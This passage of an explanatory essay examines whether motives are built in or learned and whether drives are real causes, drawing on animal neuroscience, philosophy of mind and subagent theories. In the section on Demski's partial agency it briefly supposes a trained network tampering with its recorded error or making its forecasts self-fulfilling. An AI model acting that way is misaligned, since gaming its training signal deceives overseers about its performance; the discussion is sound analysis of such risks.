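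In *Selective Associations in the Observational Conditioning of Fear in Rhesus Monkeys* (1990), Cook and Mineka tested whether monkeys learn to fear anything that frightens another monkey. They edited videotapes so that the same kind of frightened behaviour appeared to be a reaction to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower version didn't become afraid of flowers. Other monkeys learned to use the flower and snake images equally well as clues to where food was, so the flowers weren't just harder to see or remember. An earlier experiment gave a similar result with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit.

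Selection does not seem to have supplied a complete fear of snakes, since the laboratory monkeys began without one. Monkeys also don't seem to learn every fear their companions display, since these monkeys did not learn to fear flowers. Tooby and colleagues predicted this selectivity, but their model also includes a built-in dislike of snakes at close range, which must have been weak or absent in these monkeys until they saw another monkey's fear. The result adds to what genes have to supply under shard theory. Turner already allows for a built-in detector of cute faces, and a detector for snake-like shapes would be no harder to build. But if researchers found many such detectors, it would become difficult to say that only a few simple rewards are built in. Lehrman's followers can rightly point out that nobody knows how the readiness to fear snakes develops, but their position gave no reason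 to expect a difference between snakes and flowers.

### Brain cells that come to tell males from females

In behavioural experiments, we have to infer the built-in part. With a microscope small enough for a mouse to carry on its head, researchers can watch individual cells while the animal gains experience. For *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex* (2017), Remedios, Kennedy and colleagues watched cells in a part of the hypothalamus that controls mating and fighting, and that biologists had traditionally considered hard-wired.

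The male mice had lived alone for at least four weeks, had never mated, and had never met an adult from outside their litter. On each of three days, a mouse received five visits from males and five from females, in mixed order. The researchers recorded between 175 and 300 cells per mouse each day and calculated the correlation between the cells' responses to males and to females. A high correlation means the two sexes activate largely the same cells.

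On the first day, many cells responded to both sexes. By the third day, the correlation between responses to males and females had fallen almost to zero in five of the seven mice. The responses never separated in the other two mice, and neither of them mounted or attacked another mouse. Of the cells that preferred one sex on the third day, a quarter had responded to both sexes on the first day, and almost half had responded to neither.

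Smelling other mice wasn't enough to separate the responses. Three males could sniff visitors held by the tail but not mount or attack them, and after three days their responses still overlapped. The responses separated in two of these males after two days of free contact. All four inexperienced males that had a single 30-minute meeting with a female attacked a strange male the next day. None of eight males without this experience attacked, even in a 30-minute test. In a version with brain recordings, the responses separated in two males that had been with a female, but not in two that had been with a male.

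The groups were very small, and the "inexperienced" mice had still lived with their mothers until three weeks old and then with their brothers for another nine to eleven weeks. The researchers excluded one mouse from the last comparison because its responses to the sexes were already separate before the experiment began. Excluding it was reasonable, since they wanted to see what causes the separation, but its responses suggest that some mice don't need sexual experience for the separation to develop. In the main group, the separation increased after a male first mounted and before he first attacked. So the separation can't explain why a male mounts for the first time, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a male needs it to attack.

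Stanford Medicine's *Male mice hard wired to recognize sex of other mice* (2019) describes a group of cells in another region, outside the hypothalamus, that responded much more to females than to males, even in males that had never mated. When researchers suppressed these cells, males neither fought other males nor mated with females. The cells still distinguished the sexes after the males were neutered, which the article treats as further evidence that the distinction is hard-wired. But removing a male's hormones does not erase his memories, and these males too had once lived with their mothers. *Neural and Hormonal Control of Sexual Behavior*, a 2020 review, notes that experience shapes a similar distinction in the medial amygdala, which is also outside the hypothalamus and helps to process social smells.

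Remedios and colleagues suggest that the machinery for mating and fighting may be hard-wired, while sexual experience directs it towards suitable targets. They also allow that the change may happen in regions that send signals to the hypothalamus. Either way, the results count against the view that an ancient part of the brain contains a circuit that is complete without experience. They fit shard theory if mating is rewarding, but something else has to produce the first mount. Lehrman would have expected experience to matter here, but when a 30-minute meeting is enough to add attacking a male to a mouse's behaviour, experience seems to be completing a nearly finished system rather than building a new one.

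### Recent work on fighting and parenting

In *Aggression experience and observation drive shared behavioural and neural changes*, Iravedra, Guthman and colleagues (2026) asked whether watching others fight also changes male mice. For eight days, ten mice fought, nine watched fights from a platform, and eight spent the same time with a toy. All then faced an experienced opponent. The watchers fought more like the fighters than like the mice given a toy. In both fighters and watchers, cells that normally inhibit activity were less active across several brain regions, including the part of the hypothalamus that Remedios and colleagues studied.

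In a separate test, the researchers reactivated inhibitory cells in six watchers shortly before the fight. These mice attacked less and were attacked more than seven control watchers. The loss of inhibition therefore seems necessary for the changed way of fighting, at least at the time of the fight. The test doesn't show how watching produced the change. Huang (2026) reported the study under the slightly misleading headline *Mice can learn to fight by watching tiny rodent cage matches*. The three groups did not differ in the total amount of attacking, only in its make-up, so the mice that had been with a toy could fight too.

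The change may begin outside the hypothalamus. *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala* (2025) found that male mice became more aggressive after watching familiar mice fight, and that this effect depended on cells in the amygdala. Earlier work by the same group showed that aggressive encounters strengthen the connections from these cells to the hypothalamus. Nobody yet knows whether watching a fight also strengthens them.

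A behaviour can also appear after an important event without the animal having learned it. Female mice that don't normally attack intruders may do so after giving birth. AZoLifeSciences' *Hormones Activate Aggression Neurons in Mouse Mothers* (2025) reports that hormones temporarily activate a dormant circuit. An experimenter who only compared mothers with females that had never given birth might have mistaken this change for learning.

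Parental care can be built in or learned. In *Neuronal Properties in the Lateral Habenula and Adult–Newborn Interactions* (2025), 11 virgin females met seven pups in turn, and became quicker and more likely to carry them back to the nest. Six of eight virgin males in the same situation attacked the pup. The males and females had the same opportunity to learn but began with different tendencies, which may have depended on earlier hormones or experience.

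Experience with pups can change the male brain too. *Brain aromatase and its relationship with parental experience and behavior* (2025) compared inexperienced male mice with males that had 5 or 27 days of experience with pups. With experience, the number of cells containing aromatase, an enzyme that makes oestrogen, increased in the amygdala and part of the hypothalamus. Fathers of several rodent species become gentler with pups and fiercer towards intruders. The increase in these cells may contribute to both changes, but the study didn't test that link.

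Two animals may also acquire the same behavior in different ways. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* (2026) compared mothers with virgin females that had learned to care for pups by observing others. Both groups retrieved pups successfully, so watching retrieval alone would not have revealed a difference between them. But when the researchers played pup calls from one loudspeaker and white noise from another, mothers preferred the calls and the experienced virgins did not. So either the two groups have different motives for retrieving pups, or the virgins need the sight or smell of a pup as well as its call.

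### How specific the built-in part is

All of these results point to something built in, but few show a motive that is complete without learning. The remaining disagreement is about how much detail natural selection supplied. A young rat may need only a built-in signal that dehydration is bad, which drinking turns off. A monkey needs something built in that makes it respond differently to snakes and flowers. But Cook and Mineka's monkeys also learned to fear a crocodile, so their readiness to learn fear can't be limited to snakes. It might cover reptiles, dangerous animals or long shapes with scales. Researchers could narrow this down by showing monkeys a frightened companion beside a hosepipe, a lizard or a leopard.

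*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* reports that activity in a mouse's hunger neurons increases the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, in response to food but not to a drug or an inedible object. This link between hunger and food could be built in, but a mouse that has eaten many meals while hungry could also have learned it, as Hall's rats learned to connect dehydration with water. A similar test with young mice that had never gone hungry might separate the positions more directly. If food produced the larger response the first time they were hungry, selection would have supplied more than a bad feeling and a way to learn from its relief. If the response grew only after the mice had eaten while hungry, the built-in part could be much simpler.

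## Whether a motive is a real cause or a convenient summary

A hungry rat eats more, works harder for food and puts up with a worse taste, and each of these changes might have its own cause in the brain. If so, "hunger" would be a summary of several processes, not the single thing people usually assume when they ask whether it is built in or learned. Those processes might also have different origins.

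In his influential learning theory of the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull treated a drive as an inner state that causes many behaviours. He linked hunger and thirst directly to the body's lack of food and water. The ethologist Robert Hinde argued in several papers between 1956 and 1960 that "drive" is often just a label for correlations between behaviours. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between these two. He thought motives are real patterns in behaviour because they let us predict what people and animals will do in cases where predicting it from their nerve cells would take far too much work.

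### Nine arrows or six

An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, by feeding it dry food or by putting salt solution into its stomach. The experimenter can then measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar to get water, and how much bitter quinine it will tolerate in the water before it stops drinking. If each treatment affected each behaviour separately, there would be nine causal links to explain. The psychologist Neal Miller pointed out that there would be only six if all the treatments acted through an *intervening variable*, thirst:

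```
No water       ---\               /--->  amount drunk
Dry food       ----->  THIRST  ------->  rate of bar pressing
Salt solution  ---/               \--->  quinine tolerated
```

Connecting m causes to n effects takes m × n arrows without the middle variable and m + n with it. Two causes and two effects need four arrows either way, but with ten of each, the middle variable reduces the number of arrows from 100 to 20.

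The shorter diagram is convenient, but it doesn't show that the rat has any such state. Clatterbuck's *Using Causal Models to Think about Mindreading* discusses the same difficulty in research on whether animals understand other minds. Statistical methods can weigh a model's fit against its complexity to show the advantages of a middle variable, but they can't test for one.

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, complained that psychologists were failing to distinguish two kinds of concept. They reserved "intervening variable" for summaries such as electrical resistance. To say that a wire has a certain resistance is only to say that a certain voltage will produce a certain current. They used "hypothetical construct" for an inferred entity or process, such as the electron, which physicists infer from their observations.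 A theory about electrons could be false even if every law about currents were true.

MacCorquodale and Meehl's main example was Hull's "habit strength", which he calculated by multiplying four terms that depended on the number, size and delay of rewards and the timing of the response. They noted that one could group the four terms in 15 ways, give each group a name, and still predict the same behaviour. If "habit strength" is just a name for the product, it exists in the trivial sense that the equation fits, but if it is meant to be a state of the nervous system, the equation might fit perfectly even if no such state exists.

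### When the measures disagree

We can test the idea that thirst is one quantity, T, and that each of the three measures rises with it. If salt solution makes rats drink more than dry food does, T must be higher after the salt, so the rats should also press the bar at least as fast and tolerate at least as much quinine. If they press more slowly, the two treatments cannot both be acting through T alone.

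*Snipping or Editing?*, a paper on whether chimpanzees understand other minds, describes a related test that the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed, which compares individuals. If the same inner state contributes to success at two tasks, animals that do well at one should tend to do well at the other. Such a correlation is weaker evidence, because alertness or good eyesight could also produce it.

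In thirst tests that Miller reported in 1956, he put salt solution into rats' stomachs. The amount the rats drank rose at first and then levelled off, while their rate of bar pressing and their tolerance of quinine kept increasing. Anyone who had measured only drinking would have concluded that the rats were no longer getting thirstier.

This is a problem for the idea that any single measure can stand for thirst, but thirst could still be one quantity. A rat can hold only so much water, so its drinking may reach a limit while its thirst is still rising. Miller concluded that researchers should use several measures.

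In 1950, Miller, Bailey and Stevenson damaged part of the hypothalamus in rats, which then ate more than normal rats when food was freely available. But they worked less hard for food and were more easily put off by bitter quinine. The damage can't simply have raised or lowered a single quantity that all these behaviours depended on. It might instead have changed one link between hunger and its causes or effects, for example by weakening the signal that ends a meal, and left hunger itself much the same. So the result doesn't refute the idea of a hunger drive, but it does show that "hunger" can't just mean whatever makes an animal eat a lot.

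### Hinde's objection and its modern version

Hinde thought we should expect such disagreements. He allowed that a drive could be a useful first guess when a researcher knows little about a group of behaviours. As evidence accumulates, though, the behaviours usually turn out to have partly different causes, and calling them all one drive then hides the differences. He also objected to theories in which a drive is a kind of energy that builds up until behaviour discharges it. These theories imply that an animal stops an activity because it has used up the energy, but Hinde pointed out that it may stop because its actions have changed what it senses. For example, a bird may stop building because it now has a nest.

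Another complaint is that explaining behaviour by drives is circular. Schultheiss and Wirth (2018) give the example of someone who explains aggressive behaviour by an aggression drive when the only evidence for the drive is the aggressive behaviour. They think biological measurements can help by providing evidence of the drive that doesn't come from the behaviour the drive is supposed to explain.

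Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, are sceptical for a different reason. They object that motives such as the desire for status, the need to belong and the "need for competence" (a proposed need to experience mastery and success) are "black boxes", because psychologists treat them as the origin of behaviour without explaining what they are or how they produce it. Murayama and Jach propose that other mental processes produce the behaviour, and that people notice the resulting regularities and interpret them as a motive. They don't think explanations based on such motives are circular, since someone who infers a need for competence from people's persistence at learning can go on to predict that people will explore or seek positive feedback, and may turn out to be wrong.

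They also show why the vagueness matters in research. Suppose psychologists want to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves pupils' maths results. They would want to hold other influences constant, which might include self-esteem. But self-esteem might also be part of having the need satisfied, in which case holding it constant would remove part of the cause they want to study. More data wouldn't settle this, because the need isn't defined precisely enough to determine what it includes.

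This seems right about many motives that psychologists have named. Others could still be real causes, and researchers can sometimes check by examining the underlying mechanism.

### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, did not want to choose between finding motives in the brain and dismissing them as fictions. He begins with six rectangles of 900 dots each, all printed by the same program. The program alternated ten black dots with ten white dots along each row of ninety, making five black bars, and then added random noise, more to some rectangles than to others.

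For Dennett, a pattern is real if the data have a description shorter than a full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Describing a rectangle of 900 dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots form bars, it can be shorter to describe the bars and list the dots that don't fit. When 1 per cent of the dots don't fit, the most efficient list of them takes about 73 bits. At 10 per cent it takes about 422 bits, and at 25 per cent about 730. At 50 per cent it takes all 900, so describing the bars saves nothing.

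Two people can therefore find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both can get rich, and Dennett sees no need to decide which of them has the real pattern.

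His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. We can predict every future state of the grid perfectly from this rule alone. Some arrangements of cells keep their identity as they move, and in principle we could combine enough of them into a computer that plays chess. To predict its next move from the rule, we would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. We could instead work out the best move for White and predict that the computer will make it. This takes far less work, but the prediction might fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the computer.

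Dennett thinks we predict people in the same way. If someone throws a brick at you, anyone can predict that you will duck, but no one could predict it by following the light to your eyes and the signals through your nerves.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that such predictions work because beliefs and desires correspond to structures in the brain, though noise partly obscures their effects. Dennett replied that if selection or learning has favoured an orderly result, many small processes can produce it even though none of them has the same order. A bird's wing, for example, conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Likewise, a person might behave as if driven by one motive even though no single part of the brain corresponds to it.

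But Dennett's standard concerns prediction, and a good predictor need not be a cause. Suppose thirsty rats scratch at the cage door. We could use the scratching to predict how much they will drink, how fast they will press a bar and how much quinine they will tolerate, so it is part of a real pattern. But training a rat to scratch wouldn't make it thirsty. Wallace (2024), who applies Dennett's idea to the objects physicists describe at different scales, also thinks it provides only part of the answer, but he adds mathematical structure rather than causation.

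### Changing the motive and nothing else

Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, replied to Murayama and Jach that A causes B if intervening on A is an effective way to change B. By this test, thirst is a cause of drinking, because changing an animal's thirst changes how much it drinks. This remains true even if we can explain the processes underneath thirst. If a lower-level explanation always meant that the higher-level one was not a cause, the mental processes that Murayama and Jach prefer would not be causes either, because nerve cells underlie them, and nerve cells would not be causes because subatomic particles underlie them.

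This argument works against anyone who thinks motives can't be causes because they consist of something else, but it works less well for the need for competence. Scarantino says we can change exploration by intervening on that need, but Murayama and Jach had questioned whether anyone knows what such an intervention would be. Scarantino's different worry is that the need may cover too much, since psychologists use it to explain both why a rat explores a maze and why a student explores possible degrees. He contrasts water, which chemists can make useful generalisations about, with air, which is too mixed for that.

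We can combine these points into a stricter test. A motive is a causal unit if two things are true:

- Changing the motive while holding its usual causes fixed changes the whole family of behaviours that it is meant to explain.
- Once we know the state of the motive, the finer details of how the brain produces that state make no further difference to those behaviours.

A motive that passes this test is part of a *causal abstraction*, a simple causal model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed system. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, 2019) sets out formal conditions for this. Roughly, we should get the same answer whether we intervene on the detailed system and then summarise the result, or summarise the system first and then make the matching change in the simple model.

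Suppose an animal has two hunger cells with activity a and b, and a researcher defines hunger as H = a + b. Whenever the animal fasts, the cells become equally active. The researcher finds that the animal always eats 2H pellets and presses a bar 5H times, so H predicts both behaviours perfectly.

But suppose the first cell actually controls only eating, with 4a pellets, and the second controls only pressing, with 10b presses. While a equals b, these rules give the same results as the researcher's. If the researcher now raises a by 3 and leaves b alone, the model predicts 6 more pellets and 15 more presses, but the animal eats 12 more pellets and presses no more than before. H was a real pattern by Dennett's standard, but it isn't a causal unit. The researcher could never have discovered this by watching the animal during a fast.

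*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay about language models, objects to causal claims about traits such as truthfulness. It argues that it is unclear where such a variable begins and ends or what would count as intervening on it, and concludes that researchers end up checking their models against their own expectations. This is close to Murayama and Jach's complaint. The warning about vague variables is fair, but researchers who can choose H still can't choose what happens when a rises by 3. People can ask the same question about a group, for example whether a company's aim predicts what will happen when its staff change.

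### Switching on hunger

Neuroscientists can now run something like this test on a group of cells in the hypothalamus called AGRP neurons, after a protein they produce. These are the hunger neurons described earlier, which quieten when an animal expects food. Fasting makes them more active. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson made these cells sensitive to light in mice and switched them on through an optical fibre. The mice began to eat voraciously within minutes, even when only about 800 cells responded to the light. They ate more when more cells responded or the light flashed faster, but the light did not make them drink.

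These mice had not gone without food, so the light had replaced the usual cause. In the same year, Krashes and colleagues activated the cells with a drug and found that mice searched intensely for food and worked harder to get it. In 2015, Betley and colleagues showed that mice, including well-fed ones, avoid cues that accompany activity in these cells. So one group of cells affects eating, effort and learning, as a hunger drive should, and the first condition of the test seems largely satisfied.

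The second condition isn't met. In 2013, Betley and colleagues found that mostly separate groups of AGRP neurons send fibres to different parts of the brain. Stimulating the fibres in some of these parts was enough to make a mouse eat, but stimulating them in others wasn't. In 2018, Alhadeff and colleagues reported that stimulating the fibres in one region of the brainstem, which had not caused eating, reduced the response to long-lasting pain. Hunger both causes eating and reduces this response in a normal mouse, because fasting activates the whole population. But a researcher can't predict what an intervention will do from the total activity without also knowing which cells it affects. This is like the example of a and b, except that several of the subgroups can each produce eating, so for eating alone it may matter less which of them is active.

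Timing is another difficulty. The cells become much less active when a hungry mouse finds food, before it has eaten much, yet the mouse goes on eating. Chen and colleagues (2016) switched the cells on while the cage had no food, then switched them off and provided food. The mice still ate a large meal, and the effect lasted for tens of minutes. So hunger can't be the present activity of these cells. They seem to set up a longer-lasting state, which would be a better candidate for the drive.

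### A persistent state of aggression

Researchers have looked for such a lasting state in aggression, in the part of the hypothalamus where a male mouse's responses to males and females become distinct after experience with females. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), Nair and colleagues recorded many cells at once while male mice met intruders. They fitted a mathematical model to the combined activity and found one component that changed much more slowly than the rest. Its time constant was more than 50 seconds, so more than a third of any rise would remain after 50 seconds without further input.

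This component increased as encounters escalated from sniffing towards attack, and it faded more slowly in more aggressive males. A nearby region had no such component during mating, and its cells responded briefly during particular actions. So although we might also explain mating by a drive, it doesn't seem to depend on a lasting state of this kind in that region.

These results were correlations. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024), Vinograd and colleagues held each male's head still under a microscope while he watched other mice fight, which produced the same slow activity. They then used pulses of light to activate small groups of cells. The effects of successive pulses added up and persisted when the cells contributed to the slow component, but with other cells the activity soon returned to where it had been. So the state is something the brain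 maintains, not just a pattern the analysis found in the data. But a mouse can't attack while its head is held still, so the experiment didn't test whether changing the state affects fighting.

Mountoufaris and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing that by using gene editing to remove the receptors for the chemical messengers oxytocin and vasopressin from these cells in adult males. The slow component disappeared and the males attacked less, although the cells' overall activity and their responses to particular behaviours decreased only slightly. Persistence therefore seems to matter for fighting, but removing the receptors may also have affected attacks in some other way. To meet the first condition fully, experimenters would have to raise the slow component in a freely moving male with no intruder present, and see whether he then seeks out, threatens and attacks opponents more readily.

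### A robot that seems to hate blue

Some systems seem to have a motive even though nothing inside them corresponds to it. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) imagines a robot that moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at any area where the image is blue enough. An observer would probably say it wants to rid the world of blue objects.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue, but the robot ignores it and keeps shooting at the hologram. Next he puts a lens over the camera that reverses colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things. Adding a human-level intelligence that can only watch the robot would not change the robot's behaviour. Alexander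 calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its program contains only a rule for when to fire, though its builders may have had a goal.

In this report's terms, the robot has a tendency, not a motive. Describing it as having a motive is mistaken but still works in most rooms, because blue objects and blue light at the camera normally occur together, like the activity of the two hunger cells during a fast. The description fails when the hologram or the lens separates them. It also saves little effort, because the robot's whole program fits into a sentence, whereas describing Dennett's chess computer by its goals replaces an enormous calculation.

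One of Alexander's readers suggested that the robot lacks sensitivity to how its decisions would affect the future. We can test for this by changing which action leads to the outcome. If a rat presses a bar because it wants water, it should learn to pull a chain instead when the bar stops producing water and the chain starts. The blue robot would keep firing its laser even if the laser stopped working and a switch on the wall could turn off the hologram. Researchers who test language models for goals also have to choose which connections between actions and outcomes to change.

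*Reducing Agents* (2018), an essay that builds on Alexander's, applies a stricter standard. It describes a robot that has won 37 games of Connect 4 in a row and whose program explicitly searches for winning moves. If an opponent covers the top of the board for a few seconds, the robot still lets go of its piece and doesn't register that it has made no move. The essay concludes that the robot doesn't have the goal of winning. This seems too strict, because people also fail to notice things that defeat their aims. If someone rearranges the pieces so that a different column wins, the robot will choose that column. The goal of winning therefore predicts the robot's behaviour in a limited range of situations, which doesn't include a covered board.

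People also have tendencies that look like motives. The essay quotes Alexander's example of a dieter who feels an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. If the cookie weren't there, he would have no urge to press a red button that sent one from the shop straight to his stomach. He wouldn't hesitate to press a green button that removed his urge. So he doesn't have a stable aim of eating cookies, though anyone who watched him give in might think he does. Someone who had missed lunch might well press the red button.

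## The view that a mind is made of partial agents

Alexander's dieter seems to want two incompatible things, to eat the cookie and to be rid of the urge. Plato compared the soul to a chariot whose driver struggles with one disciplined horse and one impulsive one, and Freud divided the mind into ego, superego and id. *The modular mind and psychiatry* traces the idea of a divided mind from Plato and Freud to present-day therapists, who may describe a suicidal patient as having one part that wants to die and another that wants to live. Some writers on AI and psychology take such descriptions almost literally. They think a mind contains parts with their own aims, and that a person's actions depend on how these parts compete and cooperate.

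### Parts with aims and parts with functions

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, put forward the best-known version of this view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He proposed that a mind consists of many "agents", each of which does something too simple to need a mind, and that groups of them, or "agencies", do the more complicated work. In one of his examples, he was getting sleepy while working on a problem. He imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and his anger kept him awake, even though that kind of problem didn't interest Challenger. Minsky explained that his "agency for Work exploited Anger to stop Sleep". He thought this trick was necessary because evolution had removed the direct connections between these agencies. If Work could switch off Sleep directly, people would wear their bodies out, and if it could switch on Anger directly, they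 would fight all the time.

Kaj Sotala developed a similar view in a series of essays that he began in 2019. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, he describes a default planner, which looks for the best thing to do, and "protectors", which overrule it when a situation resembles one that once went badly. His example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes Eric agree to everything, which leaves him no time for himself as an adult. A second protector therefore keeps him away from people who might ask for something. When some ask anyway, a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse to say no.

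Sotala connects this with a theory of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Various brain systems send them "bids" for or against an action, and a strong bid inhibits the competing systems until one action wins. Sotala uses the theory to explain akrasia, acting against one's better judgement. Suppose a man keeps checking his phone when he is bored, although he thinks letting his mind wander would be better. On Sotala's account, some of the man's subsystems favour the change and others remain unconvinced, so the old habit continues.

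Sotala calls the phone habit a subagent too, though he admits this is a drastic simplification. The habit responds to boredom with an intention to look at the phone, which we can describe without mentioning an aim. A part has a *function* if it is there because of something it does, as the heart is there because it pumps blood. It has an *aim* only if it would also try something else when its usual method stopped working. A commenter in the forum discussion *How do you define the difference between software subagents and hardware submodules?* gives the example of the auditory cortex, which can draw our attention to a loud noise while we are busy with something else. It works partly by itself, but the commenter doesn't regard it as a subagent.

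We could apply this test to Eric's second protector. Suppose his colleagues start emailing their requests. If Eric only keeps avoiding the office kitchen, he has a habit. If he soon finds reasons not to open his email, something in him aims to avoid requests, but the aim might belong to Eric as a whole. To show that it belongs to a part of him, we would also need evidence that the part finds new methods without drawing on everything else he knows and wants. For example, it might avoid email even when he is hoping for a job offer.

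### A predictor that works in one direction

A part can also have an aim but pursue it through only some of the available routes. Abram Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, a series of posts about AI and learning, used prediction as his main example. Suppose a program forecasts that 3,000 cars will use a road, and 4,000 do. The program could avoid the same error next time by forecasting 4,000, or by closing a lane so that only 3,000 cars get through. A formula that measures the mismatch between forecast and traffic would score both equally, but we expect a predictor to change only its forecast.

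Demski found the same pattern in game theory. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If your opponent knows how often you go straight, you can make her swerve more by going straight more often. But in the usual solution, a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best strategy while treating the other's as fixed, and so ignores this effect. Similarly, natural selection favours a gene as much for reducing rivals' reproduction as for increasing its carriers' reproduction, even if the population shrinks as a result.

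Demski argues that partial agents like these can persist, even though an agent that used every route would apparently do better and replace them, because training often fails to reward the extra routes. Suppose a neural network answers two questions in turn, and a slightly worse answer to the first would make the second much easier. The worse answer adds 0.1 to the error on the first question and removes 1 from the error on the second, so the total error would fall by 0.9. But ordinary supervised training compares each answer with the correct one and strengthens whatever in the network produced a good answer. After the second question, it strengthens the connections that gave the good second answer, which need not be the ones that made the question easy. After the first, it weakens the connections that gave the worse answer. Those connections are therefore penalized for the extra 0.1 of error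 each time, while others are strengthened for the easier second answer. Demski compares these others to parasites. The same connections might happen to do both jobs, but he thinks this arrangement would be fragile, because any others that could give the easy answer would share the benefit without the penalty.

Reinforcement learning is different, because its update rule credits earlier actions with later rewards, although it gives little weight to distant ones. Demski tentatively concluded that selection and learning produce partial agents by default, and he knew of no learning set-up that encouraged a full agent.

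One reader suggested that training by artificial evolution would be an exception, because networks that made later questions easier would score better on them. He withdrew the suggestion after Demski pointed out that the rest of the population would find those questions easier too.

It is less clear that partial agency would last. Demski noted that ignoring later questions does not rule out self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a public forecast that a bank will fail may frighten customers into withdrawing their money, which makes the bank fail and so benefits the forecaster on the same question it was answering. A network might also acquire an aim that happens to produce correct answers during training, such as keeping the recorded error low, and later pursue it by tampering with the record. Another reader expected that any system would start to use the routes that training had ignored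 if it could reason about its situation and really was maximising some simple function of the world's history. Demski replied that he claimed only that training can encourage partial agency while the system leaves the rules of training alone. His argument is convincing about what training rewards, but a capable system may do things that training never rewarded.

The restriction is useful in a mind with many parts. If the food predictor in Byrnes's theory could influence what the person did to make its forecasts accurate, it might do best by forecasting no food and preventing meals. Demski thinks that even an ideal full agent would need partial agents like this as parts, because it cannot plan well with a predictor that makes its own predictions come true.

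### Why selection might favour parts in conflict

Natural selection won't necessarily remove conflict within a mind, even though such conflict looks wasteful. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, showed mathematically that, under natural physiological limits, the best decision-making structure for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. In their analysis selection acts only on the whole, so the conflict doesn't come from some parts reproducing at the expense of others.

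A much simpler example than theirs shows how limits can have this effect. Suppose an animal finds fruit that would add either 2 or 6 units of fitness, near a danger that would reduce fitness by either 1 or 5. It should eat whenever the gain exceeds the loss. A brain without limits could calculate the difference in one place, but suppose each part of this brain can connect to only one sense. One part smells the fruit and pushes the animal forward with a force of 2 or 6, another sees the danger and pushes it back with a force of 1 or 5, and the stronger push wins. The animal makes the right choice in all four cases, yet the first part pushes towards the fruit even when a leopard is near, as if nothing else mattered. Making this part more moderate would harm the animal. If its stronger push fell from 6 to 4, the animal would run from a danger of 5 and lose a meal worth 6.

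The theorem shows that an optimal brain can contain conflict, not that every optimal brain does or that human brains are optimal. Bisin and Iantchev (2010) used different assumptions in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* to argue that selection would often favour divided brains. In their model, two advisory modules each recommend an action, and a third carries out the recommendation closer to its own standard. If the best action is 10, a mutation might shift one adviser's recommendation to 14. If the third module's standard is 11, the animal still does 10, as the other adviser recommends. Bisin and Iantchev compare this brain with a "unitary" one, in which all modules connect directly and every mutation affects what the animal does. Harmful mutations are much more common than mutations that reverse them, and they reduce survival and fertility only if they affect behaviour.

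Under these assumptions, a population with divided brains grows faster in the long run if the environment is stable, even if divided brains save no energy. If the environment fluctuates slightly, a unitary brain may respond to it more exactly, and the divided brain is guaranteed an advantage only above a certain level of precision. Disagreement between advisers then also helps by making animals behave differently from one another, so a change that none of them can detect is less likely to harm them all.

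This result depends largely on assuming that every mutation matters in a unitary brain, although a densely connected network can often absorb some damage. The advisers also differ only in that one contains an error, and neither has goals of its own. The model therefore better explains why a brain might keep a spare adviser than why it would contain subagents.

In both of these models, selection acts on the animal as a whole. But selection can also act differently on two genes in the same body, and the evolutionary biologist David Haig has studied a conflict that results. Suppose a mother has an infant by one man and later a child by another. A gene that the infant got from her has a one in two chance of being in the later child too, but a gene from the infant's father has no such chance. Suppose also that extra milk would increase the infant's expected number of offspring by 0.3 and reduce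 the later child's by 0.8. For the gene from the mother, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, which is more than the gain of 0.3, so selection favours restraint. For the gene from the father there is no loss, so selection favours demanding the milk. If both children had the same father, the expected loss would be 0.4 for both genes and there would be no conflict.

Selection can produce this difference only in genes whose effects depend on which parent they came from. Some genes work like this because a chemical mark made in the egg or sperm silences one copy. In mice, for example, almost all the activity of the gene for the growth factor IGF2 comes from the father's copy. Pups that inherit a disabled copy from their father have about 60 per cent of the normal birth weight, while a disabled copy from the mother has no such effect.

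The evidence about behaviour is more mixed. Children with Prader–Willi syndrome, who lack active paternal copies of several such genes, suck weakly as babies. This fits Haig's theory if those genes normally increase an infant's demands on its mother. But later in childhood they become insatiably hungry, and Haig needed a further hypothesis about weaning to explain this. Even if his theory is right, a child need not have one subagent working for its mother's genes and another for its father's. Both sets of genes help build the same brain, and opposing selection on them might produce a single appetite of intermediate strength.

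### One learner for each bodily need

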